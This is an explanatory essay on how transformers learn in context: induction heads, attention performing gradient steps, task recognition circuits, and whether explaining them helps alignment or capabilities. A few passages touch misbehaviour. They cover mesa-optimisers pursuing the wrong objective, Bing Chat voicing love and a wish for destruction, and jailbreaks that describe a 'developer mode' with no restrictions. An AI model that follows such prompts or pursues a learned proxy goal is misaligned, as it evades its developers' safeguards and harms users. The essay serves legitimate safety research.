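# Does explaining how transformers learn in context advance alignment or only capabilities?

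## What is in-context learning, and why does it matter for alignment?

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its input, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay unchanged. The best-known case is the large language model, which continues a text by predicting what comes next. A user who wants such a model to translate can give it examples instead of retraining it. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) illustrates this with a three-line prompt. The first line pairs "The cat is on the mat" with its French translation, the second does the same for "I love music", and the third has "The farmer grows vegetables" followed by an arrow and a blank. A capable model fills the blank with "Le fermier cultive des légumes". The prompt contains no instruction to translate and no mention of French, so the model has only the two completed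 lines to work from.

Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The prompt holds $K$ example pairs $(x_1,y_1),\ldots,(x_K,y_K)$ and a new input $x$, and the model has to approximate the function that links each $x$ to its $y$. Brown, Mann and colleagues brought the technique to wide attention in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as the input would hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent in these three settings. Larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

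Brown and colleagues chose the term "learning" to leave open whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) found strong evidence of recognition. When the correct labels in the examples were replaced with random ones, performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. But recognition cannot explain every case. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) cites a Google model, Gemini 1.5, that used teaching material in the prompt to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it. The paper also cites findings that larger models are more prone to let the context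 override what they learned in training.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In-context learning matters for alignment because text given to a model can change what it does after its developer has finished training and testing it.

### The computation inside a transformer

Almost all research on how in-context learning works is about the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most of its successors. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, and each of its vectors has 12,288 entries. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector there. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability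 for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the software uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further.

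Two kinds of component make up a layer. A feedforward block transforms each position's vector separately. Attention heads move information between positions, and most of the algorithms that researchers have found for in-context learning depend on them. A head holds three weight matrices. It multiplies the vector at the current position, $x_i$, by the first matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. From each position $j$ up to and including the current one it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query expresses what the current position is looking for and the keys express what each position offers. The head compares them and returns a weighted sum of the values:

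$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the exponentials (the softmax function) turn the match scores into positive shares that add up to one. If the scaled scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the first position receives about 79 per cent of the weight and each of the others a little under 11 per cent, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value.

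The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed after training, but the shares $a_{ij}$ depend on the input. Adding two finished translations to a prompt gives the last position new keys and values to attend to, which changes what it computes. The same weights can therefore carry out many procedures, depending on the prompt. In some small transformers, the procedure closely resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that training uses.

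### Probes and ablations

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers support most claims in the field with two basic tests.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the target language of a translation prompt, a researcher could record activations from many prompts, label each one "French" or "German", and train a probe to predict the label. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but a powerful probe may be computing the answer itself from features that the network never combines. Many researchers therefore prefer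 linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum. Even when a linear probe succeeds, the model may not use the information.

An ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing it, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and observing what fails. Activation patching refines this by replacing the component's activations with ones from another forward pass. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a prompt about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome", and one about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris". The researcher stores the activations from the Colosseum run, then overwrites one component's activation with the stored one during the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Rome", that component carries enough information about location to change the output. Patching in the opposite direction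 shows whether the model needed the component to answer "Rome" in the Colosseum run.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that changes the output, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part (the hydra effect). The component may still have been performing the computation before it was removed. In the most convincing explanations, a probe finds the quantity that the proposed algorithm needs, and an intervention changes the output as expected if the network uses that algorithm.

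### Learned optimisers

Safety researchers were interested in these algorithms before GPT-3. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would follow if training produced a model that was itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on a system's internal structure rather than its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the optimising.

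The base optimiser is the training process that sets a model's weights, usually some form of gradient descent. The programmers specify its objective, called the base objective. A learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, is an optimisation process that training has produced inside the model. Its objective is one that training happened to find and that worked well on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned optimiser's objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

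Their example of an inner alignment failure is an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a later maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skilfully to the furniture. The reward function can't correct this, because it no longer affects the agent's actions once training is over.

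Why would training build an optimiser at all? Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. A system faces $N$ situations, each of which calls for its own policy, and the base optimiser has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend (one bit halves the set of candidate policies). A model able to do $x$ bits of optimisation while running costs $f(x)$ to find, and the base optimiser spreads the remainder over the $N$ situations as ready-made tuning. Each situation then receives

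$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where $f'(x) = N$, provided the budget is large enough to reach that point. Adding run-time optimisation helps until one further bit requires $N$ bits of training. A greater variety of tasks therefore favours learned optimisers, and internet text, with its many small tasks, looks like a case of large $N$. The argument is only suggestive. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

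They also explained that interpretability would matter because whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and behaviour alone cannot establish that. They wanted a method to determine whether a system performs optimisation, what it optimises for, and which information it takes into account. In-context learning later gave researchers a concrete candidate to examine, although they disagree about whether its algorithms have goals in any sense relevant to safety.

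### Why in-context learning makes safety harder to assure

A developer trains a model, tests it on a sample of inputs, and releases it with its weights fixed. Users then give it other inputs, some far longer or stranger than any in the sample. If the model can learn from those inputs, its behaviour in use depends partly on what it learns after testing.

Anwar and colleagues list explaining in-context learning as the first of 18 foundational challenges for the safety of language models. They argue that unexplained in-context learning makes assurance, meaning any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, "significantly harder". A prompt might give a model a dangerous new ability or get around its safeguards, and without understanding the mechanism, nobody can predict which prompts will do so. They compare this to certifying bridges and nuclear reactors, which engineers could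 hardly do without the underlying physics. They also point to a theoretical result that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function if it receives the right prompt. Taken at face value, this would mean that no safety training could prevent every unsafe behaviour. However, the proof relies on hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it is weak evidence about the models that companies sell.

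The practical evidence is better. Millière describes how Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, declared its love for a journalist and wrote of a desire for destruction. Microsoft then changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each user's text, and the chatbot's behavior improved markedly. Attackers also put instructions in a model's context, for example by describing a fictional "developer mode" with no restrictions. Millière concludes that this vulnerability is closely tied to the flexibility that makes the models useful, and that removing the vulnerability would severely damage that flexibility.

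That judgement was about the models of 2023. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) reports that recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, often refuse openly harmful requests. It says the remaining weakness is in handling requests whose harm depends on circumstances the user doesn't mention, which safety training often overlooks. Context can also make models safer, as it did in studies reviewed by *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) that put safety reminders or well-chosen examples in the prompt. The same paper discusses evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which then serve as context for the rest.

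None of these cases requires a learned optimiser. In-context learning would be a safety problem even if it only involved recognising familiar patterns, though the remedy might differ.

### One explanation, two uses

Researchers disagree about whether explaining in-context learning helps or harms alignment. Some hope that people who know which algorithm a model runs on its input can foresee what a prompt will teach it, notice when it is learning something harmful, and perhaps intervene. Others worry that engineers can use the same knowledge to identify which parts of a transformer are most useful and build a better version. Bereska and Gavves observe that interpretability had historically done little for capabilities, but they list recent exceptions, including new architectures inspired by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict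 what followed it. The communities interested in these two uses also overlap. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), include researchers from universities and safety organisations as well as staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models.

A result advances alignment if it lets people predict, detect or control unsafe behaviour better than they could without it. A method would qualify if it predicted which prompts would overcome a model's refusals more accurately than testing a sample of prompts could. So would a monitor that detected a model adopting a harmful task from its context before this showed in the output, or an intervention that stopped the model from learning the harmful task without stopping it from learning useful ones. A correct explanation that does none of this may be good science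 and may help later work produce such results, but it has not yet made any system safer.

A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in how efficiently they do it, that results from a piece of research. Examples would be an architecture that learns more from the same prompt, or one that learns equally well with less computation. The research must have contributed to the increase, which a citation alone doesn't show. A paper introducing a new architecture may cite interpretability work that had no influence on the design, and engineers may have found the same idea by trial and error.

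Some results can advance both alignment and capabilities. Anwar and colleagues note that alignment requires certain capabilities, such as recognising ambiguity and inferring what a person intends, and that a developer with bad intentions could use alignment techniques to make a system more dangerous. A method that made models follow their context more faithfully would make a developer's safety instructions more effective and improve the product, but it could also make an attacker's prompt more effective.

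## Which learning algorithms have been found inside small transformers?

Researchers have found three procedures for in-context learning inside small transformers. Some networks use induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. Others fit a linear model to the examples in steps that closely resemble gradient descent. A third group identifies which process from the training data produced the input and retrieves the rules learned for it. The strongest evidence comes from networks of one to seven layers, and most of it from artificial tasks. Researchers choose these tasks because they can calculate the best possible answer and compare the network's answer with it, which they can't do for ordinary text.

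### Induction heads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the induction head with the sequence ABCAB. The model has to predict what follows the second B, and since C followed the first B, C is a sensible guess. An attention head can easily find the first B, because the two tokens are the same, but copying from that position would only produce another B. The head has to attend to the next position instead, but the letter C by itself contains no information about what came before it.

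Transformers get round this with a pair of heads in different layers. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token into the current vector. The vector for C then also records that B came before it. An induction head in a later layer builds its query from the current token and its keys from these copies:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Matches the query "B"? |
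|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

Most of the attention weight therefore goes to position 3. The value there comes from the token C, and the head's output raises the probability of C. The procedure works for any tokens, including random strings that never occurred in training, so it is more than a memorised table of common word pairs. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this, because the key at position 3 has to depend on both B and C, and a key in the first layer depends on only one token.

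In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic investigated how much in-context learning these heads account for. They define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Different mechanisms can meet this definition. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a variant in which an earlier head copies the position of the matching token, and the induction head then attends to the token one place after it.

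"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, from one-layer networks without feedforward blocks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, using snapshots saved during training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is broader than few-shot prompting, since it covers anything in the text that helps. In models with more than one layer, the advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period of training. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

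The models' predictions changed as the algorithm implies. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains that mistake, while a general improvement in language skill wouldn't.

Even so, two things that appear together may have a common cause. During the same window, models might learn to combine heads across layers in many ways, with induction heads being only the most visible result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

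$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. A key can now reflect two neighbouring tokens without using an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show that improvement. They did, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than before.

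Ablations provided the most direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only networks, almost all the in-context learning they were measuring disappeared. In small networks that also had feedforward blocks, induction heads clearly contributed, but the team considered it only suggestive evidence that the heads accounted for most of the in-context learning, because attention and feedforward layers can jointly produce an effect. The team did not ablate its large models and had only about 15 snapshots of them to compare.

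Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads need not match tokens exactly. In the 40-layer model, one head that passed the random-sequence test could also sort made-up phrases. The prompt labelled phrases such as "June grape" (a month and a fruit) with one number and "blue pear" (a colour and a fruit) with another. When the model labelled a new phrase, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier phrases of the right type. They compare this retrieval by similarity of meaning to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which bases its output for a new case on the most similar old ones.

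### How one attention layer can perform a gradient step

Retrieval can only return what the context already contains, or a blend of it. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks about 3. Most people would answer 6, which isn't in the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) showed how an attention layer can move a prediction towards such an answer.

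The task is to fit a line $y = wx$ to the examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Training by gradient descent would start from some weight $w_0$ and reduce the squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

The gradient at $w_0$ is $\sum_i (w_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. A step against it, with learning rate $\eta$, gives the new weight

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i.$$

Multiplying both sides by the query input $x_q$ gives the new prediction:

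$$w_1 x_q = w_0 x_q + \eta \sum_i \underbrace{(y_i - w_0 x_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{x_i}_{\text{key}}\;\underbrace{x_q}_{\text{query}}$$

The sum on the right is an attention operation. Each example contributes its current error, weighted by the product of its input and the query input. Standard attention applies a softmax to these products. Von Oswald and colleagues omit the softmax, which gives linear attention. If a linear attention head uses the example inputs as keys, the query input as its query and the errors as values, and the layer scales the result by $\eta$, the output equals the change that one gradient step makes to the prediction. The same algebra holds when the inputs are vectors and $w$ is a matrix. The layer computes the prediction that a model with the new weight $w_1$ would make, without computing $w_1$ itself.

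With the two pairs above, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the errors are 2 and 4. The gradient is $-(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = -10$, so the weight rises from 0 to 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. Attention gives the same number without calculating a weight:

$$0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 0.1 \times 30 = 3$$

The construction also updates the examples so that a second layer can continue. It subtracts the improved model's prediction from each label, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. Attention on these errors adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 \times 3) = 1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. Gradient descent gives the same result, since its second step raises the weight to 1.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6, the least-squares answer.

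Least squares reaches 6 directly by dividing the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, which is 10, by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5, to get a weight of 2. Linear attention has no division operation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent performs this division implicitly, by repeated multiplication and addition.

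### What training finds

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem had a newly drawn linear rule, usually with ten input numbers and ten noise-free examples. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent on 10,000 new problems, using the best learning rate they could find for the gradient step.

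The errors were the same, and the predictions responded almost identically to changes in the query. Since different algorithms can produce similar outputs, the team also examined the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a network that used the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. The team also tested inputs larger than any in training. Gradient descent became much less accurate on these, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones, and the trained layer's accuracy fell by the same amount. In this very simple network, knowing the algorithm was enough to predict how the layer would fail on unfamiliar inputs.

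The match is less complete in deeper networks. These generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues traced the difference to an extra operation on the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j$$

$X$ holds all the example inputs, and $\gamma$ is a single number. The operation shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which the examples vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. With this addition, which they call GD++, gradient descent closely matched a network that applies the same layer twice. It also matched the performance of a five-layer network once they tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. But averaging that network's weights with the constructed ones, using the same rescaling, increased the error. The match was also looser when they restored the softmax function.

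All these networks received each input and its label together in one token, which no language model does. When the team put inputs and labels in alternating tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its performance jumped, the output of its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The network apparently used that layer to combine each input with its label, leaving only the second layer to learn from the pairs. The team couldn't train the network without a softmax in the first layer. Softmax makes it much easier for attention to pick out one position and copy from it.

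### Optimisers that arise from next-token prediction

The networks in those experiments were trained to solve regression problems, but language models learn by predicting the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues asked whether prediction alone would also produce an optimiser.

Their data came from artificial dynamical systems, which turn each state into the next by a fixed rule. In the simplest case, a matrix $W^*$ multiplies the current vector and the system adds a little noise:

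$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}$$

They drew a new matrix for every sequence, so a transformer couldn't do well by memorising one. It had to estimate the rule from the part of the sequence it had already seen. The team's hypothesis was that it would do so by reducing an in-context objective, the quantity that a learned optimiser reduces or increases while it processes one input:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

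$\Phi$ is the network's running estimate of $W^*$. The loss is the squared error from the worked example, with each observation as the input and the next one as its label. The team call the supposed process a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimiser.

A network needs pairs of inputs and labels before it can optimise this objective. The team trained standard transformers with seven attention layers, with each observation given as one token, and found that the first layer produced these pairs, a step they call token binding. This layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, and a linear probe on its output could recover the previous observation almost perfectly. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, the first layer retained several past observations. The theory predicts this, because one partial observation isn't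 enough to determine what comes next.

They next studied simplified networks made only of linear attention, and supplied the pairs ready-made. A single trained layer carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, each head had 3,200 parameters, but the trained matrices consisted mostly of blocks close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The team replaced each of these blocks with a single number, which reduced each head to 16 parameters. This compressed version performed almost as well as the original, but it was still hard to read as an optimisation algorithm, so it did not yet explain how the network worked.

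For deeper networks they therefore proposed an algorithm and looked for signs of it. Stacking plain gradient steps works poorly in a model that reads from left to right, because an early position can be corrected only with the little data that precedes it. In their alternative, most of the layers prepare the current observation by approximately multiplying it by

$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1},$$

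where $S_{t-1}$ holds the earlier observations and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the estimate from becoming too large. Each layer improves the approximation. After this preparation (preconditioning), one gradient step gives the regularised least-squares answer. In the worked example, ignoring the $\lambda$ term, the preparation amounts to dividing by 5, which turns the 10 in the gradient step into the correct weight of 2.

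If trained transformers work this way, linear probes should recover both the observation to be predicted and the preconditioned current observation more accurately from later layers. Both probes improved with depth and context length, in linear networks and in standard transformers. The preconditioning probe is more informative because nearly any good predictor will get closer to the answer in later layers, whatever its algorithm, but few would need to compute that particular inverse. Neither probe shows that the network uses the information, though. In a talk on this work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) described the probe result on his slide as "cherry picked".

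The team also found that the errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell over the course of a sequence in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The team had tuned the algorithm's settings to make it as accurate as possible, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more impressive. As a further check, they built a mesa layer, which solves the least-squares problem exactly, and a two-layer network containing one outperformed all the standard transformers they tested.

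But similar errors don't prove that two algorithms are the same. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) trained a small linear-attention network on regression with a single input. Its average squared error was 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5. Yet the network seems too simple to carry out four steps by the known construction, so it probably reaches that accuracy in another way.

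Perhaps the most persuasive result of von Oswald and colleagues comes from giving the transformers trained on dynamical systems an ordinary regression task, with inputs and labels in alternation: $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks could use the examples, but their errors rose briefly before they fell. Language models sometimes show the same pattern, known as early ascent, and its cause had been unclear. Token binding is a possible explanation. The first layer pairs every token with the next, so the optimiser fits the meaningless step from $y_1$ to $x_2$ as well as the real one from $x_1$ to $y_1$. A least-squares program working from the same overlapping pairs also got worse before it improved. When the team placed a tuned separator token between the examples, the transformers did considerably better.

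Here too, understanding the mechanism helped explain a failure and suggested a remedy, but the failure was a small loss of accuracy on an artificial task. In the talk, von Oswald called the setting "very, very toyish", and he and his colleagues write that their systems are far from language models because they use continuous numbers and lack language's deep hierarchical structure.

### Retrieval and regression compared

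The two accounts agree about the first step, token binding. The previous-token head in an induction circuit does this by putting two neighbouring tokens into one vector, so that a later layer can treat them as an input and its output. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in-context learning improves suddenly when the circuit forms because the model can't optimise anything until it has assembled a set of examples.

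The accounts differ about what happens next. An induction head compares the query with every stored input and returns a blend of what followed, dominated by the closest matches:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i \,\mathrm{softmax}_i(\beta\, x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly all the weight to one match. With the pairs (1,2) and (2,4), a query of 3 and $\beta = 1$, the second pair receives about 95 per cent of the weight and the prediction is roughly 3.9. Raising $\beta$ brings the prediction closer to 4 but never above it, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Regression instead fits a rule to the pairs and applies it to the new input, which gives 6.

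The least-squares rule and an induction head can give the same answers on some data. Suppose every token's vector is at right angles to all the others, so no two tokens are even partly similar. The least-squares rule then maps each token to the average of whatever has followed it, and an induction head with a large $\beta$ returns the same average. The two methods give different answers only when inputs resemble one another to varying degrees and the network can use those resemblances to generalise. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly argue that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

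On the dynamical systems, where the methods differ, the evidence favours regression. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the softmax attention layers one at a time with linear layers trained to imitate them. With input vectors of sufficiently high dimension, replacing any layer but the first hardly affected the error. Sharp retrieval is impossible without the softmax, so the later layers can't have depended on it. Retrieval would also have suited this task poorly, because close matches become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Its error grew with the number of dimensions, whereas that of least squares barely changed as long as the context grew in proportion.

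But these systems followed linear rules, which least squares fits almost perfectly. Text consists of separate symbols and often repeats itself, so copying works well. Each group found an algorithm suited to its data, and neither result shows which one a model trained on both kinds of data would learn.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) adds another candidate, mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent often used for quantities such as probabilities, which must stay positive and add up to one. It also reviews work that extends the gradient account to higher-order methods, which use information about curvature to converge faster. According to the survey of earlier work in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, transformers can implement several standard statistical methods and choose between settings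 by checking which predicts held-back examples best. However, a proof that a transformer can run an algorithm is much weaker evidence than finding the algorithm in a trained one.

### When a network recognises instead of learning

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) built a setting in which a two-layer transformer can do either, and found a separate circuit for each.

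Their data came from ten-state Markov chains. Each chain moves at random between states, following a table that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. They fixed $K$ tables before training and generated every training sequence from one of them. A network can predict well in two ways. It can count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence so far, which also works for tables that weren't used in training. Or it can identify which of the $K$ tables is in use and apply the probabilities stored in its weights, which requires a shorter sequence but fails on new tables. Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs.

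The network's strategy depended on $K$ and on the length of training. It always started by counting how often each state occurred. It then memorised the tables if there were fewer than about 94, and abruptly learned to count transitions if there were more. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables, further training made it gradually switch to memorising and lose accuracy on new tables. Above 7,000 it should go on counting transitions indefinitely, although Gibson and colleagues estimated this limit by extrapolation because they could not train the network for ever.

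They traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Counting relied on an induction head that averages over all the matches. If C has followed B three times and A has followed it once, the head gives C a probability of about 75 per cent. Memorising relied on a circuit that they call a task recognition head. The first layer again joins neighbouring states, and a feedforward block turns each pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

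$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The last feedforward block combines the average with the current state to produce the prediction. The average is a function vector, an internal activation that represents the task and can make the network perform it on another input. Gibson and colleagues, who call it a task vector, confirmed its role by activation patching. When they took the vector from a sequence generated by one table and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first table.

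Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary near 94 to how quickly each circuit forms. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many tables there are, while memorising takes longer as their number grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the subsequent training, and the other falls behind. Two interventions supported this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the table in use raised it about tenfold. So the algorithm a network ends up with can depend on which one it learned fastest, as well as on which would eventually be more accurate.

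Gibson and colleagues also help explain the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw during training. In a simplified transformer, two numbers control the formation of an induction head. One measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and the other measures how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose copied state matches the current one. Neither reduces the error much alone, so the error stays almost level while both are small and drops sharply once both have grown.

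Slight regularities in the data start this growth. For example, a random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous state. When the team removed that regularity, attention to the previous state grew more slowly, following the curve their theory predicted. The theory also correctly predicted how the time to form an induction head increases with sequence length in transformers trained with plain gradient descent, but it didn't cover more sophisticated training methods or ways of encoding position.

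The task recognition head can do more than memorise. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a stripped-down model that couldn't form an induction head, the same design could predict sequences from new tables as well as counting does. It needed a wide variety of training tables and an average vector with room for all 100 transition probabilities. Researchers therefore can't tell which circuit a network is using from its good performance on new tables, and have to examine its internal computation.

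## Do large language models learn from context in the same way?

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that some setting of the weights would make a transformer carry out gradient steps on its examples. A proof is enough to establish this, and the linear-attention construction provides one. The second, stronger claim is that training small transformers on regression produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues supported this by comparing the trained weights and predictions with the algorithm's. The third claim, which matters most for alignment, is that a language model trained on ordinary text also carries out gradient steps on the examples a user gives it. Testing this requires a model that nobody trained for the purpose. If the claim is true, the model's answers should change as gradient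 descent would change them, and they should also change when researchers interfere with the algorithm's intermediate results.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) adds another proof, for prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. It proves that attention can combine these attempts in much the same way as REINFORCE, an algorithm for learning from rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may not find the weights that such an algorithm needs.

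The experiments on small networks also don't settle whether language models learn this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers trained the regression networks on lists of input-output pairs from the same family of problems they later used to test them. Internet text has no such constant structure, and a language model has to handle many unrelated tasks.

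### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues compared giving a language model examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it (training it further) on the same examples. They used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and four classification datasets. AGNews sorts news stories by topic, SST-2 sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and CB and RTE test whether one statement follows from another. The model received one, two, four or eight examples. The team fine-tuned either all the weights or only the value matrix $W_V$ of one middle or late layer. They chose $W_V$ because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the linear model's starting weights there.

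They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next tokens prompting and fine-tuning shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. The two methods differed clearly on all three measures. Reordering the examples changed the model's predictions less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on AGNews was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512, the latter comparable to what prompting reached with only a few. With a single example, prompting roughly matched the accuracy of some version of gradient descent on every dataset, but which version it matched varied.

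Shen and colleagues also argue that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas standard gradient descent is not, because it adds up the errors on all of them. Across ten orderings of eight examples, LLaMA's predictions varied more with prompting than with fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. The argument has a gap, because a transformer that reads from left to right and performs several gradient steps would also be sensitive to order. It can correct an early example using only the examples before it.

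Their argument from the weights is weaker still. The construction requires more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. But the same computation in rotated coordinates would fill those matrices with non-zero numbers, so the shortage of zeros doesn't rule it out.

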